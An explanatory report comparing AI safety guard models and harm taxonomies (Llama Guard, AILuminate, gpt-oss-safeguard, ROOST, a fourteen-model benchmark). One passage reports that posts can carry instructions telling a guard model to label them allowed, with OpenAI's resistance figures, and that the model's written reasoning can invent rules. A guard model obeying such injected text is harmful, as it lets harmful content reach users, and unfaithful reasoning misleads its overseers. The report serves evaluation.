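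Llama Guard 3 also had a fourteenth category, code interpreter abuse. A code interpreter lets an AI model run programs, and a malicious user might try to make it overload a server, break out of the isolated environment where its programs run, or gain privileges it should not have. Meta's newer Llama models could use such tools. MLCommons had written its list for chat, and the closest category on it was a general one for cybercrime. Neither Meta nor anyone else needs the consortium's agreement to add a category.

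These changes also affected deployers, because Meta renumbered the category codes between versions. The code "S5" meant specialised advice in Llama Guard 2 but defamation in Llama Guard 3. After an upgrade, software that relied on the code alone would have treated defamation as specialised advice, without any error message.

Llama Guard 4, Meta's newest guard model, was released more than four months after AILuminate but still has elections as a separate category, so it follows the structure of the proof of concept, plus Meta's own addition, rather than that of the finished standard. Meta also uses the categories to judge users' prompts, whereas under the AILuminate guidelines labellers judge only the reply and use the prompt as context. Ghosh and colleagues state that the group did not develop the taxonomy for assessing the risk of actual harm.

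### The same text under different lists

Other developers divide up harm differently. Google's ShieldGemma has four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. WildGuard's taxonomy has thirteen, the same number as version 0.5, but includes false information and social stereotypes. The WildGuard model only classifies a text as harmful or not, without naming a category. NVIDIA's Nemotron model has 23 categories, including profanity, political misinformation and "needs caution".

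Here are three example replies from a chatbot. In the first, it calls a software update "fucking brilliant". In the second, it gives the wrong date for an election but tells the user to confirm it with the election office. In the third, it gives the right date with no disclaimer. The verdicts below are based on the written definitions, and a model's output may differ from its policy.

| Taxonomy | Swearing as praise | Wrong date, with disclaimer | Right date, no disclaimer |
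|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| ShieldGemma | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| WildGuard | Probably safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

AILuminate and Llama Guard give different results for both election replies, although Meta took its categories from MLCommons. Meta defines the elections category as factually incorrect information about voting, so a wrong answer violates it even with a disclaimer, and a correct answer doesn't need one. Both definitions are defensible, but a deployer who saw that both lists cover elections would expect the same results from each. A chatbot tuned to satisfy one could fail the other on the same answer.

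The lists also differ on swearing, but here the reason is that profanity matters to some products and not to others. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* reproduces the definitions of the scores that Google's Perspective API gave online comments. The main toxicity score covered rude or disrespectful comments likely to drive people out of a discussion, while a separate score for severe toxicity was much less sensitive to positive uses of curse words. The operators of a newspaper's comment section and a gaming forum could reasonably have chosen different scores.

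The user's age matters too. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) also lists categories from MinorBench, a child-safety test that treats any encouragement to use alcohol or tobacco as a violation. AILuminate's definition of self-harm, however, explicitly allows replies that encourage smoking, because the smoker does not intend the damage.

### The argument over a shared list

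Supporters of a common list want results that people can compare. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which presents a small classifier built on AILuminate's categories, argues that verdicts under a home-made taxonomy can't be compared across systems or cited. A shared list also saves work. Vidgen and colleagues compared their list with 17 others and found similar categories throughout, which suggests that many teams had been writing nearly the same list.

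In practice the comparability is only partial. The developers of that small classifier merged the twelve hazards into seven because some had too few training examples, then added extensions amounting to two categories. They left out elections because they considered this part of the standard unstable. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic, follows the MLCommons list but notes that several organisations still use their own definitions. New lists also keep appearing. In December 2025, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks to a collection that had grown to over 1,700 coded risks, though these cover far more than chatbot replies.

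One objection is that industry has too much influence over the categories. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Mattson said the benchmark deals with "product safety", meaning hazards from users or to users, and called this focus "near-term, practical, business value oriented". This excludes harm to people outside the conversation, such as the environmental impact of running the model. The defence is that a benchmark can only cover what it can test, and Ghosh and colleagues openly say their method cannot test environmental impact. The overlap with 17 other taxonomies also makes it hard to argue that companies kept an obvious category off the list. Their influence is easier to see in the decision to test single chatbot replies, which made bias and cumulative harm difficult to include from the start.

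The charge of American bias has more direct support, because the group concedes it. Ghosh and colleagues write that a global, multilingual team wrote the guidelines in American English and in line with US cultural norms, and that there was no public comment period. They present the list as a minimum to which providers can add stricter rules. This lets providers fill gaps in the list, but it doesn't fix a definition that is wrong for a particular country. For example, a local developer can add a category for caste abuse, but it's harder to add a rule that contradicts an existing one and still report a comparable score.

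Critics can also point to the pace of revision. Vidgen and colleagues expected to update the taxonomy frequently, yet its twelve categories have not changed since 2024. Stability is valuable because every change makes old scores harder to compare and may force maintainers to retrain their models. Llama Guard 4 shows how slowly even one revision spreads. Deployers who can't wait may prefer a model that applies a policy they write themselves, but they would lose the comparability that the shared list was meant to provide.

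### What Indian experts were able to change

In 2024, MLCommons funded Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that works on online abuse, to write 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes. This is the best-documented attempt to fit the categories to another country. Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) describes six online workshops with 24 experts, including social workers, journalists and psychologists. Many of the experts belonged to or worked with the groups that such abuse targets.

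Marital rape is not an offence in India, so a strictly legal reading of "sex-related crimes" would have excluded it. Tattle told the experts to include any act they believed is or should be a crime, and added acid attacks and caste honour killings to the scope. MLCommons treats replies that only state facts about a crime as safe, but the experts pointed out that in India it is illegal to identify the victim of a sex crime or reveal the sex of a fetus. Tattle therefore included prompts that ask for such facts.

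Tattle started from a United Nations definition of hate and counted political affiliation as one of the identities people attack. Of its 1,000 hate prompts, 35 target political identity. AILuminate's definition expressly permits demeaning people for their politics, so a chatbot could answer those 35 prompts with abuse without violating the hate policy.

Tattle also looked at Hindi prompts from another MLCommons supplier. The hate prompts were plainly translations from American English, and several were about prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets in India. Tattle's own prompts cover religion, caste, tribe and region. They are probably the project's clearest gain, because a chatbot could pass the translated test and still repeat slurs that Hindi speakers meet every day.

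The experts had much less effect on the categories themselves. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026), an ethnographic study of Tattle's work, reports that contributors wanted to change the category from "sex-related crimes" to "sexual violence". AILuminate kept the old name and still accepts factual replies. Tattle recommended tying the definitions to international frameworks and letting one prompt belong to several categories, an idea Vidgen and colleagues had already raised. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a reply can fall under several hazards, but the benchmark scores it under the category of its prompt. Tattle published its report the same week MLCommons launched AILuminate, too late to influence that version. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* states that the prompts went into the Hindi benchmark, which MLCommons still described as in development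 in mid-2026.

Not all contributors wanted a larger role in governing the data. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues found that most saw dealing with technology platforms as Tattle's responsibility. They also found that some journalists who had faced physical violence did not see online abuse as their most urgent problem. One contributor, however, pressed for more independence and control over the dataset's licence.

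Cost also limited the project. Tattle paid contributors 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual Indian rate for such work, and concluded that funders would find this too expensive for a larger dataset. Yet paying all 24 experts to attend every workshop, including a later top-up, would have cost about $4,400, excluding staff, translation and counselling. That is about a twentieth of what one large company pays MLCommons in yearly dues.

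## gpt-oss-safeguard and the ROOST Model Community

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that reads a written policy. Tattle's experts had written prompts for MLCommons' benchmark but could not persuade the consortium to rename one of its categories. With a model like this, they could have defined "sexual violence" themselves and tested the definition the same day. OpenAI prepared the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit it had helped to found. On the day of the release, ROOST opened its Model Community, where users of open guard models can exchange experiences with the developers.

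### How the model applies a policy

gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Both are versions of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight general-purpose models, with further training for this one task. OpenAI had developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. During training, the model labelled content under a policy and received a reward when its label matched the judgment of human experts, which taught it to work out how a policy leads to a verdict.

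A deployer sends the model a policy in ordinary language along with the content to judge, which can be a user's message, an AI reply or a whole conversation. The deployer also sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The model writes out its reasoning and then its conclusion. The deployer's software determines what action to take, and staff can read the reasoning when a conclusion looks wrong.

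Take an imaginary forum for people who pick wild mushrooms. The moderators are worried about poisoning and write a two-line policy:

- Violating: telling someone that a mushroom they have found is safe to eat.
- Allowed: naming the likely species, or stating general facts about which species are edible.

Two members comment on a beginner's photo. One writes, "Definitely a chanterelle. We fried a panful last night and nobody got sick." The other writes, "Probably a chanterelle, which is edible, but show it to someone at your local club before you cook it."

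In the first comment, naming the species is allowed. The remark about dinner concerns other mushrooms, but it plainly encourages the beginner to eat this one. The policy doesn't mention implied assurances, so the model has to infer what the moderators meant. If it labels the comment as allowed, the moderators can read the reasoning, notice the gap and add a sentence: "An implied assurance counts as telling someone."

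That catches the first comment and probably the second, because "probably a chanterelle" and "which is edible" together imply that this mushroom is edible. The moderators want to keep the second comment because it sends the beginner to an expert, so they add an exception for comments that tell the reader to have the mushroom checked in person before eating it.

| Policy | "We're all still here" | "Show it to someone at your local club" |
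|---|---|---|
| First version | Allowed | Allowed |
| Implied assurances count | Violating | Violating |
| Exception for in-person checks | Violating | Allowed |

Each change took one sentence and no retraining. But if the moderators had tested the new rule only on the first comment, they would have missed the damage to the second.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers one internal test and two public ones. In the internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels were right under every policy. The public tests used ToxicChat, a collection of messages people sent to an open-source chatbot, and a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022.

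| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 46.3% accuracy is a strict measure because the model must be right under every policy at once. If a model is right with probability $a$ under each of $k$ policies, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability $a^k$. A score of 46.3% would then correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy if there were five, or about 93% if there were ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't calculate the accuracy for a single one.

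Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard slightly beat gpt-5-thinking, a much larger OpenAI model of the time, on the internal test, which OpenAI called especially surprising. The extra training raised the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's score over plain gpt-oss by 13.8 points on that test, but by only about 2.5 points on each public set. The larger model also does no better than the smaller one on the public sets. A forum with one short policy may therefore lose little by running the 20-billion-parameter version, which needs far less hardware.

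These results don't show how well the model applies policies written outside OpenAI, because OpenAI used its own internal policies for the 2022 dataset and a short prompt adapted from some of them for ToxicChat. The mushroom forum's moderators write differently from OpenAI's policy staff, so they would have to run their own tests. Another reason to test is that gpt-oss-safeguard scored low in an independent comparison of fourteen guard models. OpenAI also published only accuracy and F1, so a deployer can't tell whether the model mostly misses harmful content or mostly flags harmless content.

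### Cost, delay and unreliable reasoning

For more complex risks, OpenAI suggests training a dedicated classifier, which can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard given enough good labels. But in the launch announcement it also recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for highly nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle badly. The choice probably depends on whether the deployer has the labels. A large platform with years of moderators' decisions about a stable category can train a classifier, while a small platform facing a new kind of scam has no examples to train on.

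Each judgment also takes time and computation. A model that reasons in writing may produce hundreds of tokens before it reaches a label, as ROOST (2026) noted when it welcomed a faster competitor. Besides filtering content with small classifiers first, OpenAI sometimes shows the user the reply immediately and runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so it can still intervene if the reply is unsafe. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches. OpenAI uses the most computation when a product is new, starting with strict policies and adjusting them as it learns the risks.

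The written reasoning is also less dependable than it looks. OpenAI did not directly train its content, because it wanted the reasoning to stay informative, and warns that the reasoning can include invented material that doesn't reflect the policy in use. A moderator might believe an explanation based on a rule that isn't in the policy, and then rewrite a rule that was fine.

People can also put instructions to the model in their posts, such as a final line telling it to label the post as allowed. OpenAI ran a similar test in which a system message told the model not to output "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user message tried to trick it into doing so. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time, compared with 78% for its plain gpt-oss counterpart, and the smaller one resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64%. Training for classification seems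 to have made the models easier to trick, and OpenAI writes that it doesn't know why. The models were acting as chatbots in this test, so they could resist more or less often when reviewing posts.

There is little evidence about how well the models classify content in languages other than English. OpenAI tested them on a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages, again as chatbots. At high reasoning effort, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. As OpenAI points out, this exam doesn't measure how well the models apply a content policy in those languages.

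### Policies need upkeep too

With Llama Guard, Meta decides which categories the model learns. With gpt-oss-safeguard, whoever writes the policy decides, and most deployers have never written one for a machine. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) acknowledges that even experienced teams struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules. In March 2026 OpenAI therefore published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. They cover six areas:

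- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, and everyone.ai, which studies how AI affects children, advised OpenAI on the scope of the policies and on difficult cases. Several areas the policies cover have no counterpart among MLCommons' twelve hazards. AILuminate permits replies that encourage smoking, which a policy on age-restricted goods would presumably forbid for a 14-year-old. The same copy of gpt-oss-safeguard can apply either rule, depending on the policy it is given.

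OpenAI calls the teen policies a starting point and encourages developers to adapt, translate and extend them, adding that they don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies. *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face, had raised this kind of gap days after the model's release, when it welcomed the open model as only the beginning of what a healthy safety ecosystem requires.

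A deployer who copies a teen policy becomes responsible for maintaining it. If OpenAI later corrects the original, the copy doesn't change, and a deployer who has edited it must work out which corrections still fit. The mushroom forum has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its moderators need to number each version of the policy, record which version produced each verdict, and keep a set of borderline comments with the correct verdicts. They should rerun the whole set after every edit and whenever they change models, because two models can apply the same wording differently. Without those records, a member who appeals against a removal can't find out which rule applied at the time.

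### ROOST's founders, money and staff

ROOST is a US public charity that launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord formed it. ROOST puts its initial funding at $28 million, while Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* gives $27 million. ROOST also lists several foundations and institutes as partners, including the Knight Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, but the list doesn't show how much each gave.

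ROOST's president is Camille François, a Columbia University professor and former principal researcher at Google. ROOST's *Meet Our Team* shows that two other senior staff came from Google. Anne Bertucio, the chief operating officer, ran Google's open-source office, and Juliet Shen, the head of product, worked on abuse detection there after similar jobs at Snapchat and Grindr. ROOST appointed its first board of directors in late 2025 and added three members in 2026, including Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

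ROOST maintains two software tools, Osprey and Coop, and publishes numbered releases of both. Osprey applies a platform's rules to events as they happen, and human moderators use Coop to review flagged content. The models in the ROOST Model Community, however, remain the responsibility of the organisations that made them.

### Which models have joined

| Model | Maker | Purpose | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
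| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Applies a written policy and explains its reasoning | October 2025 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | Zentropi | Applies long written policies quickly and cheaply | May 2026 |
| Suicide Prevention Guardrail | Mila, a Canadian AI institute | Detects suicide risk in conversations with AI | By August 2026 |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | Answers yes-or-no policy questions about text and images | August 2026 |
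| Sentinel | Roblox | Finds severe risks in large volumes of chat | Between August and October 2026 |
| PII Classifier | Roblox | Detects personal information | Between August and October 2026 |
| PolicyLM-1.7B | Musubi | Scores text under several policy categories at once | October 2026 |

Some newer models apply a deployer's policy without writing out their reasoning first, which saves time. PolicyLM has 1.7 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model. It processes the policy and the text together and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category in a single pass. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) call this kind of system a "decision model" and consider it fast enough for live chat, where a check that takes seconds comes too late.

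Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, a hosting company's page about a smaller version, describes two ways to use the model. A deployer can keep NVIDIA's fixed list of harms or enter new category names with short rules. Because the model outputs a set of probabilities, the deployer can also set a separate threshold for each category. However, the model doesn't explain its scores. If PolicyLM had allowed the comment about last night's chanterelles, the moderators would have seen a low score and had to guess which words in their policy caused it.

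According to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Mistral built Shieldstral for its own use, to screen training data and moderate its product Vibe. Mistral therefore has a reason to keep improving the model even if no one in the community asks it to.

### A hackathon, a guide and a workshop

ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI held a one-day hackathon in San Francisco on 8 December 2025. Chang, Jernite and Shen report in *Open Collaboration in Action* that 75 people worked on policies, model tests or practical applications. One team built an assistant for handling users' appeals. Another tried humanitarian aid policies in languages other than English, which OpenAI's own tests had not covered.

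A third team gave gpt-oss-safeguard controversial statements without any policy and checked which ones it labeled "good". If a model has built-in preferences, they may affect its classifications wherever a policy is vague, leaving the deployer with less control than the design suggests. Chang and colleagues report no test results for these projects and mention no later changes by OpenAI to the model.

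The selection guide, *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*, came out on 6 October 2026. The first part gives deployers four questions to ask about a model: how accurate it is on their own policy, what it costs at the scale they need, how fast it is, and how easily they can steer it when the policy changes. The second part covers routing, including when to pass a case from a small model to a larger one, where to set thresholds, and when a single model is enough. Ponak and colleagues write that the advice came from running models on real content.

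ROOST wrote the guide with Musubi and published it the day Musubi's model joined the community. The guide also shows how to combine PolicyLM with Roblox's classifiers for live chat. The four questions are sensible, but a deployer should treat the worked examples partly as a vendor's advice.

ROOST and Musubi followed it with an hour-long online workshop on 27 October. ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026) asked participants to bring one section of their rules and three to five examples. The organisers planned to run these through several open models and discuss where the models disagreed with the participants or with one another. ROOST promised an anonymised summary, but its list of posts in mid-November didn't include one.

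Five examples are enough to expose an ambiguous rule, as two were for the mushroom forum, but they are far too few to measure accuracy. A model that is right only 55% of the time would get all five right about once in twenty attempts.

### Who can change a model

The community can advise a model's maker but can't change the official model. ROOST's *Model Community* says the community connects users directly with the people who create the models, who can then use the feedback to keep the models up to date. ROOST doesn't consider building models the community's primary purpose. If users found that gpt-oss-safeguard kept misreading one kind of rule, they could report it, and OpenAI would decide whether to retrain the model. OpenAI called the first version a research preview and promised to keep working with the community, but set no date for a second version.

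Members have more control over policies. Anyone can propose a teen safety policy or an improvement to one through the community's repository, and a deployer can use the new text without waiting for OpenAI. This matters because many complaints about a policy-reading model will turn out to be about the policy, but it doesn't help with faults in the weights, such as weak resistance to hidden instructions.

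The Apache licence also lets anyone retrain gpt-oss-safeguard and publish the result, though somebody would have to pay for the hardware, collect labelled examples and persuade deployers to switch to the new version. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the release as a permanent shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That is true of copies people have already downloaded, but nobody is obliged to improve them.

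### The classifier that OpenAI did not open

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI launched a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. It is free, but organisations must apply for approval and use it through OpenAI's API instead of downloading it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the classifier also estimates whether an image is AI-generated. Platforms already find known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of confirmed ones, but they need a classifier to find new images, which have no fingerprint on file.

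One reason to restrict access is that possessing these images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled material from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hotline. An outside developer generally couldn't collect the images needed to test or retrain a downloaded copy, so open weights would bring fewer of their usual benefits.

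Deployers must also be able to act on what a classifier flags. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an approved organisation must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, because the material is sensitive. OpenAI can check this before granting access, but a publisher of open weights can't. ROOST's Coop provides both functions for free, which should let small platforms qualify.

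Open weights would also help offenders. Someone with a private copy could keep altering an image until the classifier passed it, and nobody would see the attempts. OpenAI can monitor use of a hosted classifier and close accounts, but deployers then depend on OpenAI to keep it running and have to send OpenAI their users' images.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. That fits its other estimate, that a flagged image is about twice as likely to show abuse, since the same number of correct flags out of 52% as many total flags makes precision 1.9 times as high. Among the early partners, fal measured precision, with reviewers confirming 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material, and SafetyKit measured recall, finding that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

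OpenAI documented this closed classifier more fully than its open one in some respects. The model card includes results by estimated age, race and sex, while the report on gpt-oss-safeguard has no comparable breakdown of its classification errors. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out the most troubling result, which is that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The miss rate for Black children is therefore two and a half to four times as high. Other makers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether theirs do better.

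### Funders that also make the models

OpenAI and Roblox helped found ROOST, and both have models in its community. ROOST therefore has a financial reason to praise products it is supposed to help deployers judge. Its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard shows some sign of this. ROOST said that some of the products most important for safety already relied on the released model. OpenAI described the release more modestly, as an open version of an approach it uses internally. In its tests, OpenAI listed Safety Reasoner as a separate model, which scored about six points higher on multi-policy accuracy.

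There is evidence on the other side. Zentropi, Mistral, Mila and Musubi are not among ROOST's four founding companies, and their models compete with or complement OpenAI's. François and Shen also co-wrote, with three others, the article that publicised the racial gap in OpenAI's image classifier. They praised OpenAI for disclosing the gap but wrote that it should investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement.

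ROOST also benefits from its founders' models, engineers and experience of moderating huge platforms, and would have had less to share without them. The founders' conflict of interest matters most when deployers want to know which model is better, and ROOST has mostly left deployers to test that themselves.

On 10 November 2026, six days before OpenAI's launch, ROOST announced independent research into the accuracy of child abuse detection tools, led by the researcher Rebecca Portnoff. Coop already connects to detection tools from Google and OpenAI, so a thorough study would probably have to report on the products of two of ROOST's founders.

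## Fourteen guard models compared on the same texts

ROOST mostly leaves deployers to compare open guard models for themselves. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares fourteen of them on the same 79,331 English prompts. The three researchers work at Domyn, an AI company, and published the paper at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

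They took the prompts from four public datasets and kept those that fit at least one of eight categories: violence, hate speech, harassment, threats, profanity, sexual content, suicide and self-harm, and health misinformation. They ranked the models by recall, arguing that missing a harmful item is worse than flagging a harmless one. The table shows ten of the fourteen models. Its last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

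| Rank | Model | Parameters | Recall | Precision | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3Guard-4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| 2 | Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| 3 | WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| 4 | MD-Judge | 7 billion | 70.9% | 73.2% | 31% |
| 5 | Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| 8 | EthicalEye | 0.27 billion | 60.3% | 67.1% | 36% |
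| 11 | ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| 12 | Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| 13 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |
| 14 | MetaHateBERT | 0.11 billion | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10% |

The test has 43,393 unsafe items and 35,938 safe ones, so each model's false positive rate can be calculated from its recall and precision. The paper's charts imply higher rates for some models, such as 27% for Llama Guard 4, but another accuracy measure in the paper's appendix is consistent with the rates above.

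A model that flagged every item would rank first on recall, at 100%. Because 55% of the items are unsafe, it would have an F1 of 71%, higher than eight of the fourteen models tested. Qwen3Guard leads on recall partly because it flags so many items. It ranks second on F1, behind NVIDIA's Nemotron model, and fifth on accuracy.

The models' average recall was highest on suicide and self-harm (78%) and violence (71%), and lowest on threats (43%) and profanity (51%). The self-harm figure comes from only 173 items, all from one dataset.

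Harsh and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a model's size and its recall. The correlation was 0.21, which a sample of fourteen could easily produce by chance. They call the relationship inverse, although the coefficient is positive. The fourteen models also differ in training data and policy, so the result shows only that deployers can't use parameter count to choose between developers.

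### Labels from half-sentences

About 85% of the items, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built to find out when language models continue ordinary text with something offensive. The researchers took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in half and scored both halves with Perspective API, Google's automatic toxicity scorer. The first halves average about twelve tokens, and few of them resemble a request to a chatbot.

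Harsh and colleagues labelled these items by averaging the scores of each item's two halves on each of seven scales, such as threat and profanity. They labelled an item unsafe if its highest average was above 0.5. But they tested the models only on the prompt, which is the first half of each item.

Suppose a sentence begins "The coach walked over to the referee and called him" and ends in a string of insults. If the first half scores 0.05 and the second 0.97, the average is 0.51 and the item is labeled unsafe. A guard model that reads the first half and passes it is then marked wrong. If the insults come first and the halves score 0.90 and 0.06, the average is 0.48, so the item is labeled safe and flagging the insults counts as a false positive. Such cases may be common, because Gehman and colleagues found that the toxicity is usually in only one half of a sentence.

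Many labels also depend on the exact cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would turn 17,994 unsafe items into safe ones, and lowering it to 0.4 would turn 19,519 safe items into unsafe ones. More than half of the RealToxicityPrompts items lie within 0.1 of the cut-off. Harsh and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7, and Qwen3Guard had the highest recall throughout, but F1 was much less stable. At 0.7, where only the most toxic fragments count as unsafe, IBM's Granite Guardian had the highest F1 and Qwen3Guard fell to tenth, just behind Llama Guard 4.

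The scorer has changed since 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023 in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), and the number of toxic ones fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Threat scores were among those that changed most. Harsh and colleagues appear to have used the original scores, so some of the "threats" the models missed may be fragments that the later scorer would not have flagged either. This may help explain why threats were the hardest category.

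Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgments of 100 web documents, and the two agreed 88% of the time. They also warned that toxicity detectors tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity or is written in African American English. A guard model whose developers had corrected that bias would lose points in this comparison for classifying such text correctly.

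Separating the sources changes the recall figures considerably. BeaverTails, the second-largest source, contributes 11,553 items that people labelled harmful. HarmBench and StrongREJECT contribute 257 prompts that ask a chatbot for something plainly harmful.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 80% | 95% | 100% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 67% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
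| EthicalEye | 71% | 31% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 22% | 63% | 92% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20% | 36% | 81% | 83% |

EthicalEye, a small classifier for toxic language, finds rude web fragments well but misses most dangerous requests, while Llama Guard 4 does the opposite. The overall ranking puts EthicalEye four places above Llama Guard 4 because the test has 263 times as many web fragments as plainly harmful requests. That order would badly mislead a deployer who wants to stop a chatbot from helping with violence.

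Harsh and colleagues made the same split and concluded that the rankings were consistent, which is broadly true for the leading models on the two large sources. But Qwen3Guard, the top-ranked model, scored only 55% on StrongREJECT, missing 70 of 154 explicit requests. The paper attributes this only to unspecified biases in the dataset.

### Judged by someone else's policy

The test counts profanity as unsafe, but Meta never trained Llama Guard to flag it. Llama Guard 4 catches 12% of it, while Nemotron Safety Guard, whose hazard list includes profanity, catches 85%. Llama Guard 4's low figure is therefore mostly due to a difference in policy, and a deployer might prefer Llama Guard's policy.

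Profanity, however, explains little of Llama Guard 4's overall result. Even if all 5,600 items the paper lists in that category were unsafe and a deployer left them out, the model's recall would rise only from 33% to about 36%. Harassment probably matters more, since it is the largest category and Llama Guard's list has no separate heading for it. Llama Guard 4 caught 19% of it. But the model also caught only 33% of hate speech and 30% of sexual content, both of which Meta trained it to detect. The paper's figures don't show whether those results come from the model's weaknesses or from the labels.

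The problem is more serious for gpt-oss-safeguard because every tester has to supply a policy. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a competing guard model, notes this requirement. Harsh and colleagues say in one line of an appendix that they used "NIST category-specific policy prompts". NIST is the US standards agency whose risk framework they cite. They don't print the prompts, and readers can't look up the wording in the framework because the researchers created the eight categories themselves by dividing up a broad NIST heading, "safety".

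So the 24.9% measures the model together with an unknown set of instructions. If a prompt defined harassment as a sustained campaign against a named person, for example, the model would be right to pass nearly every web fragment. The paper also doesn't explain whether the model judged each item under all eight prompts or only the one for its category. In OpenAI's own tests, which used its own policies, the same model had an F1 of about 80% on real chatbot messages, compared with 38% here. That gap is too large to attribute to the model without seeing the prompts.

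### First place or tenth

Qwen3Guard can label content as safe, unsafe or controversial. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context, or which applications may classify differently. A deployer can run the model in strict mode, which treats such content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

Alibaba's Qwen team had few examples of controversial content, so it produced the labels automatically. It split the training data in two and trained a pair of models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. The extra safe examples made the first model more permissive than the second. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team marked an item as controversial if the pair disagreed. A larger Qwen model later helped to clean up the labels. The label therefore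 marks items that were borderline for a classifier, and nobody decided for each item in which applications it would be objectionable.

Harsh and colleagues counted controversial items as unsafe, and they openly report what would have happened otherwise.

| | Counted as unsafe | Counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.0% | 46.8% |
| Precision | 68.8% | 89.1% |
| F1 | 75.6% | 61.3% |
| Implied false positive rate | 46% | 7% |
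| Rank by recall | 1st | 10th |

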